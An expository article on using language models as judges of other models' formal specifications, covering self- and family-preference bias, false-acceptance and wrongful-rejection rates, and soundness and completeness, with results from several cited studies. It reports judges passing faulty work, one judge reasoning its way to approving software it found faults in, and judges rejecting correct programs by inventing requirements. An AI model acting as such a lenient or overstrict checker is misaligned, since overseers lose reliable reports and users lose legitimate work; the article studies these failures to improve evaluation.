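# Checking a weaker model's specifications with a stronger model: judge independence and self-preference bias

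## The generator, the judge and the reason for separating them

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write a lot of text and code that somebody has to check before anyone relies on it. A common way to check it is to give it to another language model with instructions for marking it, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The model that produced the output is the generator, and the model that marks it is the judge. One model can fill both roles, but many people who set up these checks prefer a different, larger model as the judge.

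Much of the appeal of using a model as the judge is the low price. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train models to suit their users, puts the cost of a single human preference label at about a dollar or more, and that of a label from a leading model at under a cent. However, Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are biased but not very noisy. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but doesn't remove the bias.

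People now check specifications this way, along with other outputs. A specification states what a program or system must do, in ordinary language or formal logic. It is faithful if it allows exactly the behaviour its author intended. Mistakes in a specification are serious because other work depends on it. A tool called a verifier can prove that a program satisfies a formal specification, but it cannot check whether the specification matches what the user wanted. If the specification is wrong, a program can pass verification and still do the wrong thing.

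### The first position in a sorted list

The running example in *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models write formal specifications, is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. The program receives a list of n integers in ascending order and a number k. It must return the smallest position at which k occurs, counting from zero, or −1 if k does not occur. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, the right answer is 1.

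A formal specification of this has two parts. The precondition fixes which inputs are valid: the list has n entries, and no entry is smaller than the one before it. The postcondition fixes which outputs are right for a valid input. With a for the list and p for the returned position, it allows two cases:

- p = −1, and a[i] ≠ k for every position i in the list; or
- 0 ≤ p < n, a[p] = k, and a[i] ≠ k for every position i before p.

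Only the final condition requires the answer to be the first match. Without it, position 3 would pass in the example, since that entry is also 20. Agarwal and colleagues show three more drafts with equally small errors. The precondition in one requires strictly increasing entries, which excludes the list with three 20s. Another draft checks only the length of the list, so it accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3. The last has a postcondition that doesn't allow −1. A draft can allow too much (logicians call it unsound) or too little (incomplete), and all four look reasonable on a quick reading.

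The generator in this test receives the problem in ordinary language, a file with two empty functions to fill in, a few sample tests, and documentation for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. It edits the file, runs a command that tries the draft on the samples, and uses the errors to revise it. According to its instructions, its job is to write down what counts as a correct answer, not to write a program that finds one.

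In one experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave a judge the problem statement, some of the sample tests and the finished draft, and asked it to classify the draft as correct or incorrect. The judge was the same model that had written the drafts. To classify a draft correctly, the judge has to work out what the problem statement implies for awkward inputs, such as a list with repeats or a list without k, and then check whether the logical formulas treat those inputs the same way.

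### Gold labels and the two ways to be wrong

To tell whether a judge's verdict is right, the people running the check need a verdict from another source. A gold label is a verdict they take as true because it comes from human experts, tests or a proof checker. Agarwal and colleagues get their labels by running each draft on the official tests of Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and on "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs. They count a draft as wrong if it mishandles any of these. Such labels are approximate, since a draft can pass every test and still be unfaithful in a case that no test covers.

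A false acceptance occurs when the judge passes a wrong output, and a wrongful rejection occurs when it fails a correct one. For specifications, a false acceptance is usually worse. Rejecting a good draft leads to an unnecessary rewrite or takes some of an expert's time. Accepting the draft that omitted the word "first" can lead to a formal proof that a program returning position 3 is correct.

A judge's rate of agreement with the gold labels doesn't show which kind of error it makes. If 90 of 100 drafts are faithful, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time but catches none of the bad drafts. Its false-acceptance rate, the share of unfaithful drafts it accepts, is 100%. Its wrongful-rejection rate, the share of faithful drafts it rejects, is zero. Anyone deciding whether to trust a judge needs both rates.

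### Scores, choices and rubrics

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares three common ways to put the question to a judge. The judge can score one output, for instance from 1 to 10 or simply as "correct" or "incorrect". It can choose the better of two outputs or declare a tie. Or it can use a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria, and mark each one as met or not met. For the sorted list, the criteria might be that the precondition allows repeated entries, that the postcondition allows −1 only when k is absent, and that the postcondition rules out every occurrence of k but the first.

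Each form has drawbacks. If the judge chooses between two outputs at a time, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates (ten drafts make 45 pairs), as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The better of two draft specifications may also still be wrong. Scores scale better, but they can miss small differences between two outputs, and they are likely to shift more when someone replaces the judge model. A rubric shows where the fault is, but someone has to write it, and the judge won't check a requirement that the writer forgot. With any of the three, the person running the check can also give the judge a reference answer for comparison.

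The order in which a judge sees the answers can also change its verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of a set of questions twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46%, and Claude-v1 for only 24%. In 75% of cases, Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard, and even people could not always tell the answers apart. To correct for order, Zheng and colleagues propose running every comparison twice with the order swapped, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. Pombal and colleagues also swap the order, but they let a win stand if the other run ends in a tie.

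Position bias can also affect scores and rubrics, even though they present no pair to swap. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when a rubric lists possible scores, like a multiple-choice question, judges tend to favour options at particular places in the list. Shuffling the options a few times reduces the error for most models. A met-or-not-met question is less exposed to this bias because it has only two options, but they still appear in some order.

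### Why use another model

Zheng and colleagues were the first to study systematically the existing idea of using a model to mark answers, and much later work followed their approach. They wanted a cheap substitute for human ratings of chat assistants, whose answers to open-ended questions no simple program can grade. They collected answers from six models to 80 two-part questions and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters on 85% of comparisons, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%. This result greatly improved the method's reputation, though choosing the better of two chat replies is a different skill from spotting a missing condition in a formula.

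The same paper contains early evidence for both of the usual reasons to use another model as the judge. The first is that the other model may be more capable. Zheng and colleagues tested whether length alone could sway a judge by padding 23 answers with reworded copies of the lists already in them. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4, the strongest of the three, preferred it 9% of the time.

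Even a strong judge made mistakes, however. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. It could solve some of these problems itself. In one, a customer buys books costing $280 in total. GPT-4 found the right total when given only the question, but when shown an answer of $295, it added 100, 90 and 90 and got 295. Instructing it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6 of 20. Having it solve the problem separately, and then supplying its own solution as a reference, cut them to 3. These models are long out of date, but the difference between being able to do a task and being able to mark someone else's attempt at it still matters when choosing a judge.

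The second reason is that another model may be less partial. Zheng and colleagues compared how often each model won under each judge with how often it won under human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. They called this possible effect "self-enhancement bias" but did not claim it was real. The data were limited, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. A controlled test was difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

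Most later work calls the effect self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms and defines the bias as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. A stricter definition, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, is more useful because a strong model that ranks its own drafts first may be right. Pombal and colleagues add that a judge that overrates its own work may overrate all models' work, and that this is a fault but not favouritism.

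According to *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), a study of software that drafts education plans for pupils, it is standard practice to have large closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, judge smaller open models that researchers have adapted to a task. The main purpose of this set-up is to provide a judge that is stronger than the model it evaluates, and it clearly does, but a larger judge can still be biased.

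Some developers assign the two roles to separate copies of the same model. An engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, built a system in which one copy of Claude wrote software and another tested it. The engineer had found that a model asked to assess its own work tends to praise it, even when the work is plainly mediocre. Using a separate copy as the judge helped, largely because it was easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. But the judge still tended to be lenient towards model-written work, and in early runs it found real faults and then reasoned its way to approving the software anyway. This is one engineer's account of one system, not a controlled comparison. If the leniency extends to model-written work in general, using another company's model as the judge would not remove it either.

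*Can I use the same model for both the main task* (hamel.dev, 2025) argues that using the same model to generate and judge is usually fine, because the two tasks are different, and that the judge should be assessed by how well its verdicts match human labels on held-out examples. This is mostly right for a team that checks a single generator. If the judge is too lenient on that generator's drafts, it will pass bad ones, and the false-acceptance rate will rise whatever the cause of the leniency. But the argument depends on having enough gold labels, and people often use a judge because they have few. It is also weaker for comparing generators, because a judge that is accurate on one model's drafts may still be harsher on another's.

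### Same model, same family, unrelated

How impartial a separate judge can be depends on how closely it is related to the generator. The relation is closest when one model fills both roles. It is more distant when the two models belong to the same family, meaning one developer's line of models, such as the large and small versions of a single release. Models are unrelated when they come from different developers and have no known common descent.

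*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) explains why these relations should matter. When one model fills both roles, the same preferences shape what it writes and how it judges. Models in the same family usually share a basic design and much of their training text, so their preferences and biases are likely to be correlated. Family preference is a judge's tendency to overrate the outputs of other models in its family.

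Li and colleagues also describe inheritance between models. A developer may build a new model by further training an existing one, or by training on text that another model generated, and the new model is then likely to adopt the older one's preferences. The two may carry different companies' names, and in practice "unrelated" often means only that nobody has disclosed a connection. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most current models are related to some degree through inheritance, and they consider how to measure relatedness an open question.

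The most convenient judge is often a larger model from the generator's own family. For example, Gemma 3 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, could judge drafts from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 12B. This meets the first reason for separation if the larger model is also better at the task. It meets the second only partly, because self-preference in the strict sense can't arise when the judge didn't write the drafts, but family preference still can.

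Official advice does not always make this distinction. *強力な実証的評価を作成する*, the Japanese version of an Anthropic developer guide to building evaluations, includes a code sample with a comment that recommends using different models for generating and judging. The sample then uses Claude Sonnet 4 to grade the output of Claude Opus 4, a larger model from the same family. That may be good enough for rating the tone of a customer-service reply. For checking specifications, the same pairing would mean using a judge that is weaker than the generator and still from the same family.

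A judge from the same model family as the generator can also miss errors without favouring the generator's work. If both models learned from the same texts to read "the position of k" as any position where k occurs, the smaller generator will leave out the condition about earlier entries and the larger judge will not notice the omission. This is a shared error, a mistake that two models make on the same item.

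## Defining a correct specification and finding out what a judge misses

A verifier wouldn't detect the missing condition about earlier entries either, because its proof doesn't refer to the user's sentence. The judge's job is to compare that sentence with the formula.

Mathematics has the same problem. Researchers use models to translate textbook theorems into Lean, a formal language whose checker confirms that statements are well formed and proofs are valid. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level statements. Without any tools, 54 of its translations compiled, and two judges accepted 45 of those as faithful. When it could also read Lean's error messages and revise, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but failed the judges therefore rose from 9 to 76. A model that revises a draft until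 the errors stop can produce a well-formed statement of a different theorem.

One of their examples shows how small the difference can be. The textbook says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation follows this almost word for word. But Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every assumption and doesn't contain the identity. The two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the translation 6 and 10 out of 10. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

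### Soundness and completeness

Agarwal and colleagues make the idea of a faithful specification precise by treating a specification as a set of pairs. Let R_I be the set of all pairs (x, y) in which x is a valid input and y is a right output for it, according to the ordinary-language description. Let R_F be the set of pairs that the formal specification allows. The formal specification is faithful if the two sets are equal, which requires two things:

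- Soundness (R_F ⊆ R_I): the user would accept every pair that the formal specification allows.
- Completeness (R_I ⊆ R_F): the formal specification allows every pair that the user would accept.

A precondition is sound if it admits no invalid input, and complete if it admits every valid input. A postcondition is sound if it accepts no incorrect output for a valid input, and complete if it accepts every correct output. Each of the four faulty drafts for the sorted-list problem breaks one of these requirements.

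| Fault in the draft | Condition it breaks | Test that exposes it | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition requires strictly increasing entries | Completeness of the precondition | The draft rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A wrong program can pass, because the proof doesn't cover lists with repeats |
| Precondition checks only the length | Soundness of the precondition | The draft accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 | A correct binary search fails, because it works only on sorted lists |
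| Postcondition doesn't allow −1 | Completeness of the postcondition | The draft rejects −1 for k = 24, which is not in the list | No program can pass, because none can find a number that isn't there |
| Postcondition omits "first" | Soundness of the postcondition | The draft accepts position 3 for k = 20 | A wrong program can pass |

The most harmful faults are a postcondition that allows too many outputs and a precondition that admits too few inputs. With the strictly increasing precondition, the program that returns position 3 for the list with three 20s could pass, because the precondition excludes that list and nobody has to prove anything about it. The other two faults usually show up when someone tries to verify a correct program and fails. A judge is therefore most useful if it catches the faults in the first and last rows.

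### Making a specification executable

Nobody can compare R_F with R_I directly, because R_I exists only as a description in ordinary language. Agarwal and colleagues compare them on examples instead. They filtered about 10,000 Codeforces problems and selected 581 for Verus-SpecGym. Each problem needed valid and invalid inputs, and right and wrong outputs.

The site's official tests supply only valid inputs and right outputs, so they can test completeness but not soundness. Contestants' hacks supply the invalid inputs and wrong outputs needed to test soundness. If Codeforces refused a hack because the input broke the rules of the problem, that input tests the soundness of the precondition. If the input was valid and the program under attack gave a wrong answer, the input and the answer together test the soundness of the postcondition. Agarwal and colleagues discarded malformed inputs, such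 as a word in place of a number, since these would fail before the specification was checked. The average problem had 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid ones, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong ones.

A Verus specification is a logical formula, so it doesn't normally run on an input the way a program does. For each test, the evaluator first tries to prove in Verus either that the draft accepts the case or that the draft rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator compiles the draft into ordinary Rust code and runs it. This required extending an existing Verus feature, which previously could not handle the sets, maps and nested conditions that many of the problems need.

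Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, and three open models for between 21.5% and 25.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% on the completeness tests alone. Almost a fifth of its drafts passed those tests but failed the soundness tests, because they allowed some wrong behaviour as well as all the right behaviour tested.

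GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve the problems it had specified wrongly. When Agarwal and colleagues asked it for ordinary Python programs for 187 such problems, it solved 153. One of the problems it misspecified asks for a range of whole numbers to be split into pairs with no common factor greater than 1. The specification checked only that the two numbers in a pair were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Another problem asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. The specification defined a helper function that compares two rectangles on this ratio but never used it, so any rectangle would pass. A reviewer who saw the helper could easily assume that the specification enforced the condition.

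### What GPT-5.3-Codex missed in its own drafts

In the judge experiment, GPT-5.3-Codex marked its own drafts. Agarwal and colleagues excluded 54 that didn't compile, which left 527.

| | Passed every test (336 drafts) | Failed at least one test (191 drafts) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |

The judge accepted 49 of the 191 wrong drafts, a false-acceptance rate of 25.7%, and rejected 26 of the 336 correct ones, a wrongful-rejection rate of 7.7%. It agreed with the tests on 452 of the 527 drafts (85.8%), but a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 63.8%. For someone who relies on the judge's approvals, the more useful number is the share of accepted drafts that were wrong, which was 49 of 359, or 13.6%. The judge also overstated the generator's pass rate, at 68.1% compared with 63.8% under the tests. Correcting such a figure requires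 both error rates.

The gold labels are more reliable for failures than for passes, because each failure comes with a specific input or output that the draft handles wrongly, which anyone can inspect. A draft that passes may still be unfaithful, so some of the 26 rejections may have been right, and some of the 310 accepted drafts may be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a few dozen tests of each kind would catch nearly all the failures that the full set catches. This suggests that more tests of the same kinds would add little, but such tests may still miss some errors however many are run.

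The experiment measures missed errors but can't show whether self-preference caused them, because it had only one judge and that judge saw only its own drafts. GPT-5.3-Codex might have passed a faulty draft because it favours text like its own, because it misread the problem the same way twice, or because it failed to work out what a long formula implies. Any of these would produce the same 49 false acceptances. Distinguishing between these causes would require giving the same drafts to a second judge and giving GPT-5.3-Codex drafts from other models.

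### Judges that reject correct work

Other judges make the opposite mistake. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether a program met a requirement written in ordinary language, without letting them run any tests. The study used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. A specification judge checks a formula instead of a program, but it also has to work out what a written requirement demands and what it leaves open.

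The judges wrongly rejected many correct programs, and they did so more often when the instructions asked for more than a verdict. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it had to explain and propose a correction. Its false acceptances fell from 2.4% to zero. On MBPP, a larger set of Python problems, asking GPT-4o for an explanation eliminated its false acceptances but raised its wrongful rejections from 35.9% to 74.1%, and also asking for a correction raised them to 87.9%. Other models reacted less strongly or less consistently. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrongful rejections rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, while asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation reduced its wrongful rejections but doubled its false acceptances.

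Jin and Chen also sorted the 4,190 reasons judges gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48%, the judge claimed a fault in the logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. False claims about boundary cases made up 13%, and misreadings of the requirement made up 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some rejections may be defensible, since a requirement can be ambiguous and the reference program follows only one reading of it.

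To filter out wrongful rejections, Jin and Chen ran the judge's proposed correction alongside the original program and overturned the rejection if both passed the tests and behaved the same way. Averaged over the five models, wrongful rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false acceptances rose slightly for most of the judges. Part of this gain comes from using the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs pass by design, so a team with no tests could not expect as much. The same principle is still useful for specifications, where a judge that rejects a draft should have to name an input or output that the draft handles wrongly, so that somebody can run it.

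Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict depends on the model, the instructions and the material. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, an older study by Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, tested eight models as judges of programs written by those models and by human developers. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it judged half of the incorrect programs to be correct.

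Newer models can be too strict even when they are given a correct answer to compare against. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) studied formulas that state what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. For example, one requirement is that a drone and a rover can each guarantee its own eventual return to base. Six judges compared each generated formula with a reference formula, and two human experts labelled 598 of the results. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, agreed with the experts on 81.8% of these, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5.4 and 50.7% for GPT-5.2.

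The two GPT models rejected formulas mostly because of names. For example, if a generator wrote "patient_discharged" where the reference had "discharged", they would reject the formula even though the rest of it matched. Their instructions were to accept such changes if the new name fitted the request. Among the expert-labelled formulas that Llama accepted and both GPT models rejected, the experts agreed with Llama on 160 and with the GPT models on 26. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the agreement figures are lower than they would be on ordinary cases. A clearer rule about names might remove much of the difference between Llama and the GPT models.

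GPT-5.4 was also strict with its own formulas, so this strictness was not favouritism. As a judge, it accepted only 63.4% of the best set of formulas it had generated, while Llama accepted 85.6% of the same set. A judge can be biased against correct work in general, including its own.

### Why rejections become less reliable as generators improve

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues checked their judges' verdicts on the Lean translations against human reviewers. They counted a translation as accepted only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. Under this strict rule, acceptances were more reliable than rejections. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 accepted translations (95.7%) from an agent built on GPT-5.2. Of the 67 that compiled but that the judges rejected, a majority of three reviewers confirmed 54 (80.6%) as wrong.

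They then used GPT-5.2 alone to judge translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 83% of the 227 statements for each and rejected 54 translations that had compiled. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and found only four real translation errors. But on cases with human labels, the review missed about one error in six, and Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. Some of the judge's mistakes can still be confirmed without relying on a reviewer's opinion, because Lean proved that the two statements were equivalent in nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

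This doesn't mean that the judge had become worse. Suppose that a share e of the drafts is unfaithful, that the judge's false-acceptance rate is m, and that its wrongful-rejection rate is f. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

In the Verus-SpecGym experiment, 36% of the drafts were unfaithful, and the formula gives 85% as the share of rejected drafts that were unfaithful (142 of 168). If the judge kept the same error rates but only 5% of the drafts were unfaithful, about a third of the drafts it rejected would be unfaithful. A team that switches to a better generator and keeps its old judge should therefore expect a larger share of the rejections to be mistaken. It should label a new sample before sending every rejected draft back for a rewrite.

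### A small test for family preference

Only one of these studies, *Beyond Gold Standards* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), looked directly at whether judges of formal statements favour their own model series. Its judging method replaces one overall question with narrow ones about features such as quantifiers, constants and operators. The answers are combined into three scores, for logic, mathematical content and formal quality. A theorem prover adds a fourth for whether the statement is valid in the formal language, and the overall score is the average of the four. The narrow questions mostly worked better than broad ones, giving the best agreement with human rankings of pairs in 17 of 20 comparisons. However, the two human rankers agreed with each other on only about 70% of pairs.

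To test whether judges favour models from their own series, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B each judge translations by GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B into Lean and Isabelle, another formal language. The Qwen judge scored GPT-4.1's translations above Qwen2.5-7B's in both languages, and the study reports no evidence that judges favour their own series.

With only two judges and two generators, the test is too small to support much more than that. Neither judge scored its own output, so the test concerns family preference, not self-preference in the strict sense. The overall score also includes the theorem prover's part, which is the same whichever model is judging, so the table below leaves it out and averages the three scores the judges gave.

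| Language | Judge | GPT-4.1's translations | Qwen2.5-7B's translations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.955 | 0.742 | 0.213 |
| Lean | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.596 | 0.420 | 0.176 |
| Isabelle | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.960 | 0.741 | 0.219 |
| Isabelle | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.782 | 0.634 | 0.148 |

In both languages, GPT-4.1's lead is smaller when the Qwen model is the judge. Family preference would have this effect, but so would a weaker judge being less able to tell good translations from bad ones. These items had no gold labels, so we don't know how large the lead should have been. GPT-4.1 was also by far the better generator, so only a very strong bias would reverse the order, and a moderate one could easily go unnoticed.

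### What to leave to the judge

Compiling the draft is the easiest check. In Verus-SpecGym, this removed 54 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 581 drafts before any judging. Executable tests should come next wherever someone can list examples, and the examples have to include invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

The tests need checking too. Crupi and colleagues checked a set of 460 programming problems before using it and found 59 whose reference solution failed the tests. An empty function passed the tests for nine others, and a function that returned a fixed value passed for 18 more. The equivalent check for specifications is to run the tests on one draft that accepts everything and one that rejects everything. If either passes, the tests are too weak.

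If a trusted formal version of a statement exists, a proof checker can sometimes prove that a new draft is equivalent to it. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations of the same statement, and a limited search for proofs established equivalence for 113. The other 70 remained undecided and may still be equivalent.

A checker can also show that a formal statement is false or that its assumptions contradict one another. If the original statement is true, the formal version must then be wrong. *ProofPatch* (2026) compares this kind of evidence with a judge's verdicts on 1,487 statements. The judge alone was right on 84.5% of them. Adding the evidence to its prompt barely changed this, to 84.0%, because the judge already flagged most of the same statements. But on graduate-level mathematics, the judge flagged 78 of 143 statements as unfaithful and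 was right about only 40, while the checker's evidence flagged eight and was right about seven. Such evidence is rare but reliable, so it makes more sense to act on it directly than to give it to the judge as a hint.

None of this settles whether a formula expresses what somebody meant. *AIProver* (2026), a system that formalizes research mathematics, treats that question as undecidable in general and leaves it to judges, while Lean checks the proofs. The judges compare each candidate with a trusted version in another formal language, and separately with the ordinary-language theorem while the trusted version is hidden. A candidate must pass four verdicts. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), on formal versions of Euclid's *Elements*, uses two judges from different developers to score whether each proof keeps Euclid's steps, structure and assumptions, since a valid proof can depart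 from them.

The judge should check for errors in both directions. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), judges decide whether the formal statement implies the ordinary-language one, and then whether the reverse holds. For a specification, these two questions correspond to soundness and completeness. In a second version of the check, one model translates the formal statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original, and the judge compares the translation with the original.

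Either version needs an original that a person wrote. In one collection from the same study, the system that produced the Lean code had also written 1,834 of the 1,864 descriptions. Comparing those descriptions with the code mostly tests whether the system is consistent with itself. The same problem can arise in software if a model first summarizes the user's request and the judge sees only the summary.

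Some requirements are never made executable, including most of what AI developers write about how their models should behave. A judge may be the only automatic check on these. Even where tests exist, a judge can look for omissions by going through the request sentence by sentence. For example, one Codeforces problem guarantees that all but one of the rectangles in the input share a common point. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro left this guarantee out of the precondition, and without it a correct solution cannot be proved correct.

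People also overlook such things, which limits how far human labels can serve as the standard. *ReForm* (2025) reports semantic errors in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, a set of university-level problems. On 859 expert-labelled items, model judges were wrong about 14% of the time. Zhang, Valentino and colleagues describe a miniF2F problem that asks for the minimum value of an expression and gives the answer as 12. The formal statement includes the condition that the expression is never below 12 but omits the condition that it reaches 12.

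## Deciding how strong the judge should be

If people overlook missing conditions too, one option is to use the most capable model available as the judge. There are three arguments for this. First, checking an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, a computer may take years to find the prime factors of a very large number, but can check them with a single multiplication. Second, a more capable model knows more of the right answers. Third, a weak generator makes mistakes that a strong model wouldn't, so the strong model should spot them easily. People often add that a more capable judge will be fairer, but that is a separate claim with much weaker support.

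### Whether checking is easier than producing

A number's proposed factors are easy to check by multiplying them, no matter how they were found. Running a draft specification on test cases is a similar check. A judge that only reads the draft can't check it this way. To notice that the sorted-list postcondition omits "first", it has to work out from the request that only the first match counts, which is most of the work of writing the postcondition. The judge doesn't have to write Verus code that compiles, but it still has to interpret the request, which is where the most harmful mistakes arise.

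*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared the two skills on questions with known answers. Three fairly weak generators (Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B) answered questions from 21 sets of tasks. Eleven judges, most of them stronger, then reasoned step by step about each answer and marked it correct or incorrect. The judges also answered every question themselves, so the results can be split by whether the judge could answer the question. The table gives false-acceptance rates for six of the judges on MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects.

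| Judge | False acceptances on questions the judge answered correctly | False acceptances on questions the judge got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 39% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 40% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 59% |

The other five (Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Large 2) fall between these extremes.

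The first column is evidence against the idea that checking is easier. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 40% of the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly on its own, even though it only had to see whether each answer matched the option it had picked. Reading a proposed solution seems to make the judge more likely to agree with it, as happened when GPT-4 added up the cost of the books.

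All eleven judges also marked more answers correct than were correct. On MMLU Pro the excess ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 22 for Mistral Large 2. Self-preference can't explain this, since the judges were marking other models' answers. Family preference might, because the three most lenient judges (Mistral Large 2, Mistral Medium 3 and Llama 3.1 405B) all had relatives among the generators. But these figures pool the three generators, so we can't tell from them whether the judges were more lenient towards their relatives.

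The results also cast doubt on the third step, that a weak generator's errors are easy to see. The generators were weak, and even the best judge accepted a quarter of their wrong answers to questions that the judge could answer correctly.

A weaker generator also makes more errors, so the judge has to catch a larger share of them to keep the same error rate among accepted drafts. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, 36% of its drafts were wrong, compared with 13.6% of those it accepted. If a weaker generator got 70% of its drafts wrong and the judge's error rates stayed the same, 39% of the accepted drafts would be wrong. To get back to 13.6%, the judge's false-acceptance rate would have to fall from about 26% to about 6%. A strong judge therefore doesn't make a weaker generator safe to use unless that generator's errors are much easier to catch.

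### Whether better solvers are better judges

The second step has more support. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 open models as judges: Qwen2.5 in five sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, four Llama 3 models from 3 to 70 billion, and Gemma 2 at 9 and 27 billion. Each model answered mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). It then compared its own answer with each of the answers from seven other models, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, and chose the better of the two or declared a tie. Answer keys and program tests showed which answers were right. The researchers measured accuracy only on disputed questions, where exactly one of the two answers was right.

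Models that solved more problems also picked the right answer more often. Across the 11 models, the correlation between the two skills was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

However, part of this correlation comes from the design, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. If a judge chose its own answer every time, its accuracy would equal the share of disputed questions it had answered correctly, so a better solver would score as a better judge without examining either answer.

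Lin and colleagues avoided this problem because their judges marked one answer at a time and never their own. They too found that models that answered more questions correctly tended to judge better. They also tested whether the same model judges answers more accurately on questions it can answer itself.

A simple correlation would be misleading here. Judges and generators both tend to get easy questions right, and a judge that leans towards "correct" will be right about a right answer whether or not it understands the question. Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the generator's answer was right. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge answers it correctly, J be 1 if the judge's verdict is right, and A be 1 if the generator's answer is right. Each is otherwise 0. With r for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the partial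 correlation between G and J is

(r_GJ − r_GA · r_JA) / √[(1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)].

They report it for 11 judges on MMLU Pro, school mathematics problems from GSM8K and the writing tasks in MT-Bench. Of the 33 results, 25 were below 0.3 and the other eight were between 0.3 and 0.5. They conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

That conclusion is too strong. On MMLU Pro, the partial correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was 0.28, which counts as weak. But the same judge accepted 40% of wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly and 69% to questions it couldn't, a difference that matters to anyone relying on its approvals.

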